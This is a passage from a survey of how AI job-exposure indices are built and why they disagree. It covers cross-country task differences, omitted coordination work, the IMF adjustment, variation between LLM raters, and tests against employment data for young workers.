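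Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño describe the 2025 index of the International Labour Organization (ILO), by Gmyrek and colleagues, as the exception among exposure measures because it uses ISCO-08 from the start. This avoids the crosswalk and the errors that come from matching categories. Language models score the tasks, and the ILO checks the scores with a survey and expert review. The index still gives an occupation the same score in every country, although a clerk in Lagos may not do the same work as a clerk in Warsaw.

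### The same title in a poorer country

Estimated exposure is much higher in rich countries than in poor ones. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimate that 5.5 percent of jobs in high-income countries are highly exposed, compared with 0.4 percent in low-income countries. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño estimate that AI agents could take over at least part of the work in 48.7 percent of employment in high-income countries and 22.5 percent in low-income ones. They attribute the gap to the mix of occupations, since poorer countries have more workers in farming, crafts and manual labour. Their method could not have found any other cause, because it gives each occupation the same score in every country.

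The international classification of occupations, ISCO-08, is based on the assumption that people with the same job title do the same work. Tijdens and Visintin (2016) noted in *What do workers do?* that nobody had tested this on a large scale. They used the ISCO-08 task descriptions to ask workers in several countries how often they performed each task.

The worker-level estimates of automation risk showed that the assumption is weak even within the United States. Autor and Handel found that differences in tasks among workers in the same occupation also help predict their wages. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cautions, however, that their sample was small, typically 1,333 workers.

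Economists who combined worker surveys from developing and developed countries found that the same occupation involves more routine work, less analysis and less dealing with people in developing countries. These differences within occupations accounted for more of the overall gap in tasks than differences in the mix of occupations. An American task list therefore describes many jobs in poorer countries badly, even if the crosswalk matches occupations perfectly.

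It is harder to say whether American lists make exposure in poorer countries look too high or too low. Clerks there may be more exposed than American clerks if they do more routine office work, such as copying figures from one form to another, which is often easy for AI. They may be less exposed if they do more routine manual work, such as sorting and stamping paper files, which a chatbot cannot do. Eloundou and colleagues also assumed in their 2023 ratings that the worker has a laptop, which many clerks in poorer countries do not. That assumption matters more for adoption in the next few years than for what AI could eventually do.

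Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño offer one piece of evidence that their scores remain valid in other countries. Across 101 countries, the estimated share of work that AI could take over correlates at 0.86 with how much people use Claude. But richer countries score higher on both, and their residents have more computers, faster internet and more money for subscriptions. The correlation could therefore be high even if the scores were badly wrong about particular occupations.

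American task lists probably fit worst in farming, because O*NET has few agricultural tasks and poorer countries have many farm workers. As a check, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño also scored 8,229 skills from ESCO, the European Union's classification of occupations and skills, which links directly to ISCO-08. But ESCO lists skills instead of tasks, and it describes European farms.

The most direct remedy is to collect task data in each country. Economists have compiled task profiles for 427 occupations in the Philippines, which other countries with ISCO-based codes could adapt, and European researchers maintain a database of tasks across jobs in 15 EU countries. Local lists would make exposure estimates more accurate within each country but harder to compare between countries, because a difference between two national scores could reflect differences in the work or in how each country's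 researchers described it.

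## Tacit coordination work

Researchers who think exposure scores are too high often point to the work of coordinating with other people. For example, a paralegal learns that two lawyers expect different versions of a filing, works out which of them to ask, and settles the matter before the court deadline. Scores overstate jobs' exposure if such work takes up much of the week, task lists leave it out, and AI does it badly, but each of these conditions is only partly true.

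### Tacit knowledge and coordination

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people cannot fully state as rules. Coordination means fitting one's work together with other people's. Either can occur without the other. A baker who can tell by touch when dough is ready uses tacit knowledge without coordinating with anyone. An office manager who draws up a holiday rota coordinates, but could easily write down the rules. A paralegal who senses that one lawyer will accept a change only if told in person uses tacit knowledge to coordinate.

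In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), Autor described two ways for engineers to get around the problem of tacit knowledge that Polanyi had identified. They can simplify a machine's surroundings, as in a warehouse laid out for robots, or have the machine learn from examples, as language models do. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) notes that AI already picks up some tacit knowledge in training, but reports substantial gaps in science, law and coding between what people prefer and what they can put into words or check.

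A machine can learn from examples only if someone has recorded them. The legal documents used to train a model include many filings, but probably few accounts of how the lawyers in one office agreed on what to file. Much of the know-how behind coordination also applies only to particular colleagues, so examples from other offices are of limited help.

Sociologists have studied this work since at least the 1980s. Anselm Strauss, who observed hospital staff, called the effort of making separate tasks fit together "articulation work". *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) uses a 1992 definition by Schmidt and Bannon, which covers the coordination of activities, people, tasks and resources to make cooperative work possible. In *Making Work Visible* (1995), Lucy Suchman observed that the better such work is done, the less the people who benefit from it notice it. Susan Leigh Star and Strauss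 warned in 1999 that recording it can bring workers recognition but also closer surveillance. Workers may therefore have reasons not to report it.

*The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (David Deming, 2017) includes coordination in a model of production. In the model, social skills make it easier for workers to trade tasks, so each can specialise in what they do best. Deming found that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the American labour force between 1980 and 2012.

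Work psychologists use a related term, contextual performance, for behaviour that supports the organisation around a job's core tasks, such as helping colleagues, cooperating and making an effort beyond one's formal role. It only partly overlaps with coordination. A nurse who volunteers to train a new colleague shows contextual performance, while a project manager who draws up the weekly schedule is coordinating as a core task.

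### Where O*NET records coordination

How far an exposure score takes account of coordination depends on which part of O*NET the researcher uses.

| Part of O*NET | What it records about coordination | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Task statements | Formal coordination, in some occupations | Most informal coordination |
| Generalized work activities | How important it is to coordinate others' work, resolve conflicts and so on, in every occupation | What people have to coordinate |
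| Abilities | Speaking and listening | All social abilities |
| Skills | Coordination, negotiation, persuasion and social perceptiveness, in every occupation | How long the work takes |
| Work context | How often people talk face to face, and how important it is to lead or coordinate others | Which tasks require it |

Task statements cover coordination mostly when it is an official duty. One statement for financial managers begins "Approve, reject, or coordinate the approval or rejection of lines of credit" but leaves out the phone calls needed to get a reluctant colleague to decide. Deming measured social skills by averaging four O*NET skill ratings, but researchers who score only task statements don't use those ratings.

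In their 2023 study, Eloundou and colleagues warned that a list of tasks might omit some that are "tacitly required for competent performance of a job", as Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Exposure Scores*. Eloundou and colleagues added that their analysis would be largely invalid if task lists misrepresented how people work.

Lund and colleagues also describe a study in which three newer models repeated the 2023 rating exercise. The models disagreed most about supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental and physical work. Lund and colleagues take this as early evidence that task ratings are least reliable where judgement and relationships matter most. That is plausible, but the models might also disagree because task statements about supervision tend to be vague.

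### The IMF's adjustment

Pizzinelli and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund tried to correct for some of what exposure scores miss. They start from AIOE, the index that links AI applications to abilities, and lower each occupation's score according to its "potential complementarity", θ. This is meant to capture how likely AI is to support workers instead of replacing them:

adjusted exposure = AIOE × (1 − (θ − θₘᵢₙ))

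Here θₘᵢₙ is the lowest value for any occupation. It is 0.31, for hand cutters and trimmers, whose exposure score therefore stays the same.

To calculate θ, Pizzinelli and colleagues chose 11 of O*NET's 57 work contexts, added the amount of preparation a job requires, and grouped these 12 ratings into six components:

- communication: face-to-face discussion and public speaking
- responsibility: for results and for other people's health
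- physical conditions: working outdoors and close to others
- criticality: the consequences of errors, and how freely and often the worker makes decisions
- routine: how automated and how structured the work is, scored so that less routine work raises θ
- skills: the education and training the job requires

θ is the plain average of the six components, on a scale from 0 to 1.

If a lawyer with a θ of 0.70 and a telemarketer with a θ of 0.40 both have an AIOE score of 4, the lawyer's adjusted score is 4 × 0.61, or about 2.4, and the telemarketer's is 4 × 0.91, or about 3.6. The adjustment lowers exposure by 27 percent for the median occupation, which has a θ of 0.58, and by 47 percent for oral and maxillofacial surgeons, who have the highest θ, at 0.78. Across broad groups, managers and professionals move down, and clerical workers have the highest adjusted exposure.

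Coordination plays only a small part in this adjustment. Face-to-face discussion is one of two ratings in one of six components, so raising it from 50 to 100 adds about 0.04 to θ. O*NET's rating of how important it is to lead or coordinate others is not among the 11 contexts. The adjustment rests mainly on a prediction that societies will want people to stay in charge where errors are costly or personal contact matters. It does not estimate how many hours of a job AI cannot do.

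Pizzinelli and colleagues say they used their own judgement to choose the contexts, and that the adjustment may become less relevant as AI grows more accurate and people trust it more. They also note that a high θ does not protect a worker who lacks the skills to use AI.

### How much of the week it takes

The best figures on time use come from office workers. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used software logs to follow 7,137 employees of 66 large firms. Before some of them received an AI assistant, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email and 5.2 hours in online meetings. Together these took about 17 hours, or 42 percent of a 40-hour week, not counting conversations in person. But the firms recruited people who used Microsoft's office software heavily, so the figures are weak evidence about nurses or shop assistants.

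For *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) asked 227 financial analysts, management consultants and lawyers how they divide their time. By the respondents' own estimates, core activities took up 47 percent, and the rest went on communications, meetings, administration, learning and unproductive time. Only part of that remaining 53 percent is coordination.

Neither study measures how much work is missing from a task list. A paralegal's email asking a client for a contract, for example, is part of preparing the filing, which is on the list. Treating all 17 hours of email and meetings as missing work would therefore count some time twice. The hypothetical paralegal's 12 unlisted hours, or 30 percent of the week, are plausible for an office job, but no one has measured the figure across occupations.

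### Whether the lists omit it

Interviews by Wang and colleagues showed that task lists have gaps, but the results cover missing work of every kind, not just coordination. Some coordination is on the lists, and the problem there is how to rate it. O*NET lists reporting conditions to superiors by radio as a task for firefighters, and communicating objectives to pupils as a task for special education teachers. Both tasks are classed as directly exposed in the 2023 ratings but score zero in the 2026 ratings by Mouchel and colleagues.

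Putka and colleagues make the argument about omission most fully in their June 2026 review for the O*NET programme. They say that most research on AI and work equates doing a job with doing its tasks, although psychologists have long treated contextual performance as part of the job. They expect AI to affect contextual performance far less than task performance, and conclude that existing studies may have overstated how far AI can automate or assist whole jobs.

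This is only an expectation, because the review contains no ratings of how well AI helps, cooperates or keeps an organisation running. The review also concerns how much such behaviour matters to an employer, not how long it takes. Someone who calms an angry meeting may save a project in five minutes, but those five minutes would barely change a score weighted by hours.

Putka and colleagues recommend that O*NET consider 16 indices of AI's impact, four of them on contextual performance. Two would rate individual behaviours, such as volunteering to mentor junior staff, and two would rate the occupation as a whole. In each pair, one index would cover automation and the other AI that assists a person. For two further indices, language models would judge an occupation from its tasks and contextual behaviours together, because adding up separate scores can miss how the parts depend on one another.

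O*NET has no lists of contextual behaviours, so Putka and colleagues propose that language models write them for each occupation and that several models then rate them. The lists would be cheap to update, but language models learn about jobs largely from written descriptions, the records most likely to omit tacit coordination work. Interviews with workers would be a better starting point, though much more expensive.

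Putka and colleagues also suggest a way to test the indices. If the new scores measure something different from the task scores, the two should correlate less than two measures of task performance correlate with each other. If the new scores are nearly the same as the task scores, either AI affects both kinds of performance alike or the models cannot distinguish them.

They left out adaptive performance, or how well people adjust when circumstances change, because researchers disagree about whether it is a trait, a process or a kind of performance. Coordination often requires this kind of adjustment, for example when a witness cancels on the morning of a hearing.

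### How well AI coordinates

AI experts tend to rate work with other people as hard to hand over to AI. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope et al., 2025), 52 AI experts rated how much human involvement 844 computer-based O*NET tasks need, from none (level 1) to continuous (level 5). The most common rating was level 1 for computer programmers' tasks but level 4 for those of information technology project managers, who spend much of their time coordinating others. Interpersonal communication was a defining feature of level 5 tasks in both experts' and workers' ratings.

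Shao and colleagues also ranked O*NET's generalized activities, first by the average pay of the jobs that use them and then by how much human involvement they need. Interpersonal and organisational activities ranked higher by human involvement than by pay, while analysing information ranked lower. The involvement ratings are expert opinions about the AI systems of early 2025, and the experts agreed only moderately (about 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Because the tasks came from O*NET, the ratings do not cover coordination that O*NET omits.

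*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) cites a benchmark that tests models on one of the judgements that coordination requires, deciding which direction a project should take. Models chose correctly 62.3 percent of the time when the deciding evidence was already in the project's record, but 21.0 percent of the time when it would emerge only after substantial further work. Settling priorities between colleagues is often a decision of the second kind. These figures do not show how well people would do on the same decisions.

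AI may also lack information that colleagues share. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a field experiment in which some pairs of workers had to meet, talk a problem through and have AI draft a document from the transcript. The AI had no other information about their organisation. Their documents averaged 454 words, against 740 for pairs that did not follow this procedure, and received lower scores. The model that graded them favoured longer texts, but human graders also scored them lower. Of the 62 pairs with records of whether they followed the procedure, 23 could not carry it out at all. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the drawbacks of one cumbersome procedure than of the limits of AI, since a system with access to a firm's messages and calendars would have much more information.

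Even realistic tests of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step work with software tools) may include little coordination. To build their benchmark, Vidgen and colleagues had teams of professionals work on invented projects for five to ten days, playing partners, associates and customers, exchanging messages and producing files. The agents then received those files and a single instruction for each task. People had already done the coordinating, so an agent never had to find out what a colleague wanted. A score on such a test would be weak evidence of whether AI can coordinate.

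### Coordination that AI already speeds up

Much coordination is routine work with text or calendars, such as arranging meetings, taking minutes, summarising long email threads and writing status reports. Current AI systems handle this work well, so an exposure score that treats all coordination as beyond AI would be too low.

In an experiment by Dillon and colleagues between September 2023 and October 2024, firms gave a random half of the participants Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant built into their email, documents and meetings. Those who used it in more than half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a cut of 31 percent, while replying to about as many conversations as before. Their time in meetings did not change, although people used Copilot most in meetings.

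Dillon and colleagues explain the difference by noting that people can manage their own inboxes as they like, but everyone in a meeting has to agree to shorten it. Few of the participants' colleagues had Copilot, which may have made new habits harder to agree on. The change in meeting time also varied by firm. According to *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), which covers the same experiment, meeting time rose by 13 percent at six firms and fell by 9 percent at firms with significant decreases. Some firms may have held more meetings because Copilot made meetings more useful.

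Regular users also finished documents with several authors about 25 percent faster, saving roughly three days, but were not clearly faster on documents they wrote alone. Dillon and colleagues suggest that Copilot helped people keep up with their coworkers' edits. The saving is in elapsed time, not hours of work, but it suggests that AI can speed up collaboration itself.

A 31 percent saving on email is below the 50 percent that the best-known exposure scores require, so email would count as unexposed on this evidence. However, the experiment tested tools from 2023 and 2024, and AI has improved greatly since then.

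### Needing less coordination

AI can also reduce the coordination a project needs without doing any coordinating itself, by letting fewer people do the work. A team of n people has n(n − 1) / 2 pairs who might have to keep each other informed. If AI lets four people do the work of six, the number of pairs falls from 15 to 6, a drop of 60 percent, while the number of people falls by a third. Real teams save less, because not everyone has to talk to everyone else.

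Farach models a related effect on managers. Each member of a team takes up a share c of the manager's time, so the largest team one manager can lead is 1/c. AI reduces the routine part of that share but not the part f that goes on important decisions:

c = f + (c₀ − f) / (1 + γK)

Here c₀ is the share before AI, K is the amount of AI the firm uses and γ is how strongly it cuts routine coordination. Suppose each worker takes 10 percent of a manager's time, including 2 percentage points for important decisions, and AI cuts the routine part to a quarter. The share falls to 0.02 + 0.08 / 4 = 0.04, so one manager can lead 25 people instead of 10. A firm with 200 workers would need 8 managers instead of 20, even though people still make every important decision. Because those decisions would still take 2 percent of a manager's time per worker, no manager could lead more than 50 people, however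 good the AI became.

If f were zero, team size would have no limit, so the prediction depends heavily on how much decision-making stays with people. Farach assumes a value for f rather than measuring it. Farach also cites some evidence that firms become flatter when they adopt AI. One study of more than 3,100 American public firms found that they cut layers of management after adopting it, and in another, firms that invested in AI came to employ proportionally fewer middle and senior managers. Other changes at those firms may explain part of the pattern.

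A firm can hand some coordination over to software entirely by having AI agents split up a job, exchange results and combine them. But somebody still has to direct and check the agents, and Farach notes that this may take time for each agent. Handing work back and forth between AI and people also takes effort. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* cites a 2024 study in which academics who used generative AI repeatedly had to keep dividing up tasks, monitoring the output and adjusting how they worked to the system's limitations.

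### The paralegal's other 12 hours

How exposed the hypothetical paralegal's whole week is depends on what the 12 unlisted hours of coordination consist of. Suppose they divide as follows.

| Coordination work | Hours a week | Exposure score |
|---|---|---|
| Arranging meetings and tracking court dates | 3 | 1 |
| Writing minutes and status reports | 3 | 1 |
| Finding out what lawyers and clients want | 4 | 0 |
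| Settling whose work comes first | 2 | 0 |

Half of the 12 hours are exposed, so the paralegal's time-weighted score falls from 0.75 for the listed tasks to 0.675 for the whole week. If AI could not speed up any of this work, the score would fall to 0.525.

However, many published scores weight tasks equally or nearly so, and equal weights give the paralegal a score of 0.625. Adding the missing work and switching to weighting by hours would raise it to 0.675. Whether a published score is too high therefore depends on its weights as well as on the missing coordination work.

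None of these scores measures how much coordination the paralegal will have to do in future. If AI drafting lets the firm put two lawyers on a case instead of three, and coordination falls in proportion, the firm will need 8 hours of the paralegal's coordination each week instead of 12, even if AI cannot do any of it.

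## Why the well-known exposure studies disagree

The well-known exposure indexes rank the same occupations very differently, mostly because researchers define AI and exposure differently and use different human or automated raters. Almost all of the indexes rely on O*NET, so they miss the coordination work that O*NET omits. This shared gap may push many of the scores in the same direction, but it explains little of the disagreement.

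### How far apart the indices are

Epoch AI compared several older measures occupation by occupation. The two AI measures that agreed most were an early version of Felten and colleagues' index and the 2018 machine learning ratings by Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock. Each explained only 8 percent of the variation in the other (a correlation of about 0.28). The other AI measures were uncorrelated with one another. A 2019 measure by Duckworth and colleagues, who asked experts which tasks machines could already do, closely resembled only an older measure of how routine a job is.

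Newer indices resemble one another more, and the Copilot and delegation scores correlate strongly with the 2023 ratings. Yet Cohere reports that individual scores are weakly or negatively correlated. Both findings can be right, because the result depends on which scores are compared. When Claude Haiku 4.5 scored all 18,796 task statements for another index, the occupation scores had a correlation of 0.85 with ζ, which gives full credit for tools not yet built, but only 0.17 with α, which gives none.

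The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, has collected seven exposure measures in one dataset. *AI Exposure vs. Realized AI Usage* (Adhikari, 2026) lists them as the GPT-4 and human β scores of Eloundou and colleagues, two scores by Eisfeldt and colleagues, AIOE, the Copilot score and Webb's patent score. The Budget Lab combined six of them into a composite, the weighted sum that best captures what they have in common. It left out the patent score, which overlaps much less with the others. Four of the six are based on the halving test, because Eisfeldt and colleagues had GPT-3.5 apply it to the same O*NET tasks as Eloundou and colleagues. The composite therefore leans towards that test's definition of exposure.

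Adhikari compared the six scores and the composite with how much people use Claude for the work of 586 occupations.

| Score | Correlation with Claude use | Rank correlation with Claude use |
|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab composite | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Eloundou and colleagues, β, human ratings | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Eloundou and colleagues, β, GPT-4 ratings | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Eisfeldt and colleagues, all tasks | 0.34 | 0.58 |
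| Eisfeldt and colleagues, core tasks | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| AIOE | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Tomlinson and colleagues, Copilot | 0.26 | 0.49 |

The scores rank occupations in roughly the right order but predict the amount of use poorly, with none explaining more than 13 percent of its variation. Claude use is concentrated in a few occupations, with programmers and software developers accounting for over 13 percent of it and the most exposed tenth of occupations for about 45 percent. Adhikari also had to drop occupations without matching Claude data, which tend to have low exposure scores. Including them would probably have raised the correlations, because the scores distinguish desk jobs from manual jobs better than they distinguish among desk jobs.

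The differences are easiest to see in single occupations. The table includes an index from *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026), which estimates how easily developers could train AI to do each task.

| Occupation | Ranks high for | Ranks low for | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant operators | Webb; Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink | Eloundou and colleagues | They monitor equipment and write little |
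| University teachers | Felten and colleagues, language-model version | Webb | They work mostly with language, which few older patents cover |
| Chief executives | Eloundou and colleagues | Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink | They read and write a lot, but nobody can easily score their decisions |
| Food preparation workers | OECD capability gap | Webb | The work needs little language or reasoning but a lot of handling |

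### Different kinds of AI

Some of the studies measure exposure to different technologies. The patents Webb used predate generative AI and often describe systems that learn a fixed relationship, such as how to sort farm produce. According to Epoch AI, Webb's AI scores are therefore high for farming and mining and low for sales and office work, where language-model indices tend to be high. Treating Webb's scores as an older version of the 2023 ratings would misread both.

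Exposure estimates also depend on when they were made. BLS now combines five indices, three of which rate what AI could do in theory, based on systems no more advanced than those of mid-2023. Most of the five focus on language and leave out image and video generation.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink tried to look further ahead. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and receives a higher reward for better attempts. This works best where a computer can simulate the setting and someone can check the result. The researchers had a language model give a score of 0 to every O*NET task that requires a body, which was 43.9 percent of the tasks it scored. It rated each of the others from 1 to 10 on eight features, including how easy the result is to verify and how soon feedback arrives. If S is the average of the eight ratings,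 the score of a task is

R = 100 × (S − 1) / 9

A task with an average rating of 6.4 scores 60. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by their importance.

This index and the 2023 ratings are strongly correlated overall, but they differ much more on non-physical tasks. Data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks score highest in this index. Musicians and microbiologists score high in the 2023 ratings but low in this index, because their work is physical, hard to simulate or a matter of taste.

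Changing the definition of AI also changes which workers appear most exposed. The 2023 ratings generally rise with pay, whereas average R is 34 for the lowest-paid tenth of workers, peaks at 43 in the eighth tenth and falls to 39 for the highest-paid tenth. R is also higher for mid-level staff than for entry-level workers or executives. These scores describe how well tasks suit one training method, and nobody yet knows whether AI will take over the most trainable tasks first. A company may not find it worthwhile to build a training environment for a rare task, even if the result is easy to check.

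### Definitions, units and weights

Researchers who agree on the technology can still disagree about how much time it must save before a task counts as exposed. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) sets the threshold at a 25 percent saving beyond existing productivity tools, while Eloundou and colleagues set it at 50 percent. The 31 percent that regular Copilot users saved on email would count as exposure only under the lower threshold. With that threshold, nearly all British jobs had some exposure in 2023/24, although only a minority were heavily affected.

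Other definitions have no time threshold. AIOE depends on whether AI is related to an ability, and the Copilot scores depend partly on whether the AI finished the task. A job can score high on relatedness and low on completion without contradiction, for example when AI can discuss a legal case fluently but often gets the filing wrong.

The effect of the unit is hard to isolate because researchers who change it usually change the definition of exposure too. Adhikari's results suggest that the choice of unit matters little for predicting the order of Claude use, since AIOE, which rates abilities, does nearly as well as β, which rates tasks. Similarly, Dominski and colleagues found that switching between whole tasks and subtasks changed the scores but left the tasks in a similar order. The unit can still change a particular occupation's rank a lot, as when AIOE ranks accountants high relative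 to mathematical technicians.

The two scores by Eisfeldt and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison of weights because they use the same rating method. One counts all of an occupation's tasks and the other only the core tasks. Their rank correlations with Claude use are 0.58 and 0.57. These similar correlations fit Dominski and colleagues' finding that weighting barely changes occupation scores, so the choice of weights is unlikely to explain why whole indices diverge.

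### Identical tasks, different AI raters

Exposure scores can vary widely with the model that rates the tasks, even when the taxonomy stays the same. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 rate the same O*NET tasks with the same instructions that Eloundou and colleagues used in 2023, and compared the results with GPT-4's original ratings. The average exposure score ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, and pairs of models gave the same label to between 57 and 73 percent of tasks.

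The share of highly exposed occupations varied even more, from 3 to 51 percent, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* Some accounts confuse the two ranges. IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), by Yin, gives 14 to 51 percent as the share of highly exposed occupations, but the paper's 3.6-fold difference is in average exposure. A share can easily vary more than an average. If the cut-off is around 0.5, few occupations pass it when the average score is 0.14, but about half may pass it when the average is 0.51.

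The models differed most about office and professional work. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that GPT-4 rated economists 10 percent exposed, GPT-5 just over 50 percent and Claude 80 percent. Claude also rated accountants highly exposed, while Gemini rated them much lower. Claude gave high scores to many jobs that involve managing people, from chief executives to factory supervisors, while Gemini scored them very low. Because task statements about supervision are vague, the models may have relied on different assumptions about what these jobs involve.

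Some of the increase since GPT-4 may reflect real progress. GPT-5 gave scores about twice as high as GPT-4's on average, and newer models have more information about what AI can do. But ratings based on a newer model's own abilities don't follow the 2023 instructions, which assume a much weaker AI system. Progress also can't explain the gap between the scores from Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, which both came out in 2025.

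Yin and colleagues then used each set of scores to estimate AI's effect on employment, comparing how employment changed in more and less exposed places and groups of workers after generative AI arrived. For individual workers, the largest estimate was 2.4 times the smallest. For counties, the estimate ranged from a statistically significant fall in employment to a statistically insignificant rise, depending on which model had rated the tasks.

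Random errors in a score usually shrink an estimated effect towards zero without reversing its sign. But the models disagree systematically about particular kinds of work, which can reverse the sign, as a hypothetical economy with four equally large occupations shows.

| Occupation | Change in employment | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | −6% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Programmers | −2% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
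| Managers | +6% | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Cleaners | +2% | 0 | 0 |

If occupations that score above 0.5 count as exposed, rater A's exposed occupations are clerks and programmers. Their employment falls by 4 percent on average, while employment in the other two grows by 4 percent. Rater B's exposed occupations are programmers and managers. Their employment grows by 2 percent on average, while employment in the other two falls by 2 percent. An economist using the same employment figures would find that AI exposure goes with job losses under rater A's scores and job growth under rater B's.

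AI raters do not always differ this much. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated their rating exercise with three newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3. Gemini's occupation scores correlated at about 0.97 with those from the other two, and the averages were 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100. Their instructions split the judgement into eight narrower questions, and averaging the answers cancels some of the differences specific to each model.

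Part of that high correlation comes from the rule that physical tasks score 0, which the models applied the same way to at least about 94 percent of tasks. If two models agreed perfectly on which 44 percent of tasks are physical, and the other tasks averaged 52 points with a standard deviation of 15, the correlation across all tasks would be about 0.84. This would be true even if the models' scores for the other tasks were unrelated. The actual task-level correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the models agree about office work, though the similar averages are an improvement on the 3.6-fold difference.

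Yin and colleagues recommend that researchers report results from several models. They also object that the method is circular, because AI is rating what AI can do, and warn that rerunning old instructions with a new model biases the results relative to the original scores. Mouchel (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, agrees that older scores need regular reassessment and proposes giving the model outside evidence on which to base its ratings. This makes the basis for a score easier to inspect, but the model still has to interpret the evidence.

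### Why agreement is weaker evidence than it looks

Yin and colleagues' experiment shows that two indices can differ greatly even when they use the same task list. Choosing abilities instead of tasks, or American tasks instead of British ones, therefore explains only part of the disagreement. When indices that share a taxonomy agree, they can all be repeating the same error from it.

All five indices that BLS combines rely on O*NET. One uses its abilities, one its intermediate work activities and three its task statements. Three of the five also rely, directly or indirectly, on the halving test. BLS converts each score to a percentile, takes the median of the three theoretical indices and the median of the two that use chatbot records, and sorts occupations into four categories.

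The theoretical median depends heavily on the halving test. If an occupation is at the 90th percentile for Eloundou and colleagues, the 85th for Eisfeldt and colleagues and the 40th for AIOE, the median is 85. AIOE sets the median only when it falls between the other two. Using percentiles also removes any disagreement about the amount of exposure, on which the AI raters in Yin and colleagues' experiment differed greatly. BLS presents the median only as a way to compare occupations, and it is reasonable for that purpose.

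Averaging the indices has a similar limit. Suppose five indices share an error of typically 10 points because O*NET omits the same work from all of them, and each also has an independent error of typically 10 points. The typical error of one index is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points, while that of the five-index average is √(10² + 10²/5), or about 11. Adding more indices would bring the error closer to 10 points but never below.

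The Economic Innovation Group (EIG 2025), a research organisation in Washington, tested employment effects with five exposure measures from four papers and argued that agreement among them makes the results more credible. It does somewhat, because a result that appears with only one measure may come from a quirk of its rating method. But the five results are not independent confirmations, and a worker survey or a separately collected task list would be a stronger check than another index that starts from the same O*NET entries.

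### Which index predicts jobs and pay

Before ChatGPT, researchers had little AI use to test the indices against. Epoch AI describes a study of job advertisements by Acemoglu and colleagues. The study found that companies whose work was more exposed to AI advertised more AI jobs and fewer of the exposed jobs. The pattern appeared with Webb's scores and those of Felten and colleagues, and less robustly with the 2018 machine learning ratings. Across the whole economy, lower hiring was linked to broader measures of automation but not to the AI indices.

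Other researchers tested the scores against O*NET's survey question on how automated a job is. Frey and Osborne's probabilities and the 2018 ratings were both higher where automation had increased, but neither helped explain the increase once the researchers accounted for ordinary features of the job, such as whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of work.

The most prominent test since ChatGPT is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from the payroll company ADP, which cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five equal groups by GPT-4's β score. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups after November 2022 and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent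 lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81), up from a gap of 15 percent in July 2025.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample. The gap for young workers comes mostly from reduced hiring rather than from people leaving or losing their jobs.

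The gap persisted when the researchers replaced β with measures based on the 2018 machine learning ratings, AIOE and its later version for generative AI, or the Copilot scores. How people used AI mattered more than the choice of index. Using Anthropic's records, the researchers separated occupations where people mostly hand tasks to Claude from those where people mostly use it as an aid. The declines were concentrated in the first group, while employment in the second was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. An index that adds both kinds of use together would hide this difference.

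Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen describe these results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. The gap is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys, and more and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* objects mainly to the timing. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall takes young workers below that baseline.

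Remote work is another possible cause of the fall in entry-level hiring. The Financial Times describes research, based on job advertisements that offer remote or hybrid work, that found it may explain the fall better than AI does. But the gap remained when the ADP researchers accounted for how common remote work is in each occupation. Many jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to language models, so separating the two effects depends heavily on how accurately researchers measure each one.

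Studies that find no effect conflict with these results less than they seem to. EIG found no widespread decline in exposed jobs with any of its five measures, and the ADP records show none for workers as a whole. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* cites a Yale Budget Lab analysis that found no evidence that language models had affected American employment or wages. A fall confined to new hires in their early twenties could easily be too small to show up in such totals. Equitable Growth also cites a tracker that found more unemployment claims among highly exposed workers who were highly educated, lived in San Francisco or worked in technology, though its creators say other changes in the economy could explain this.

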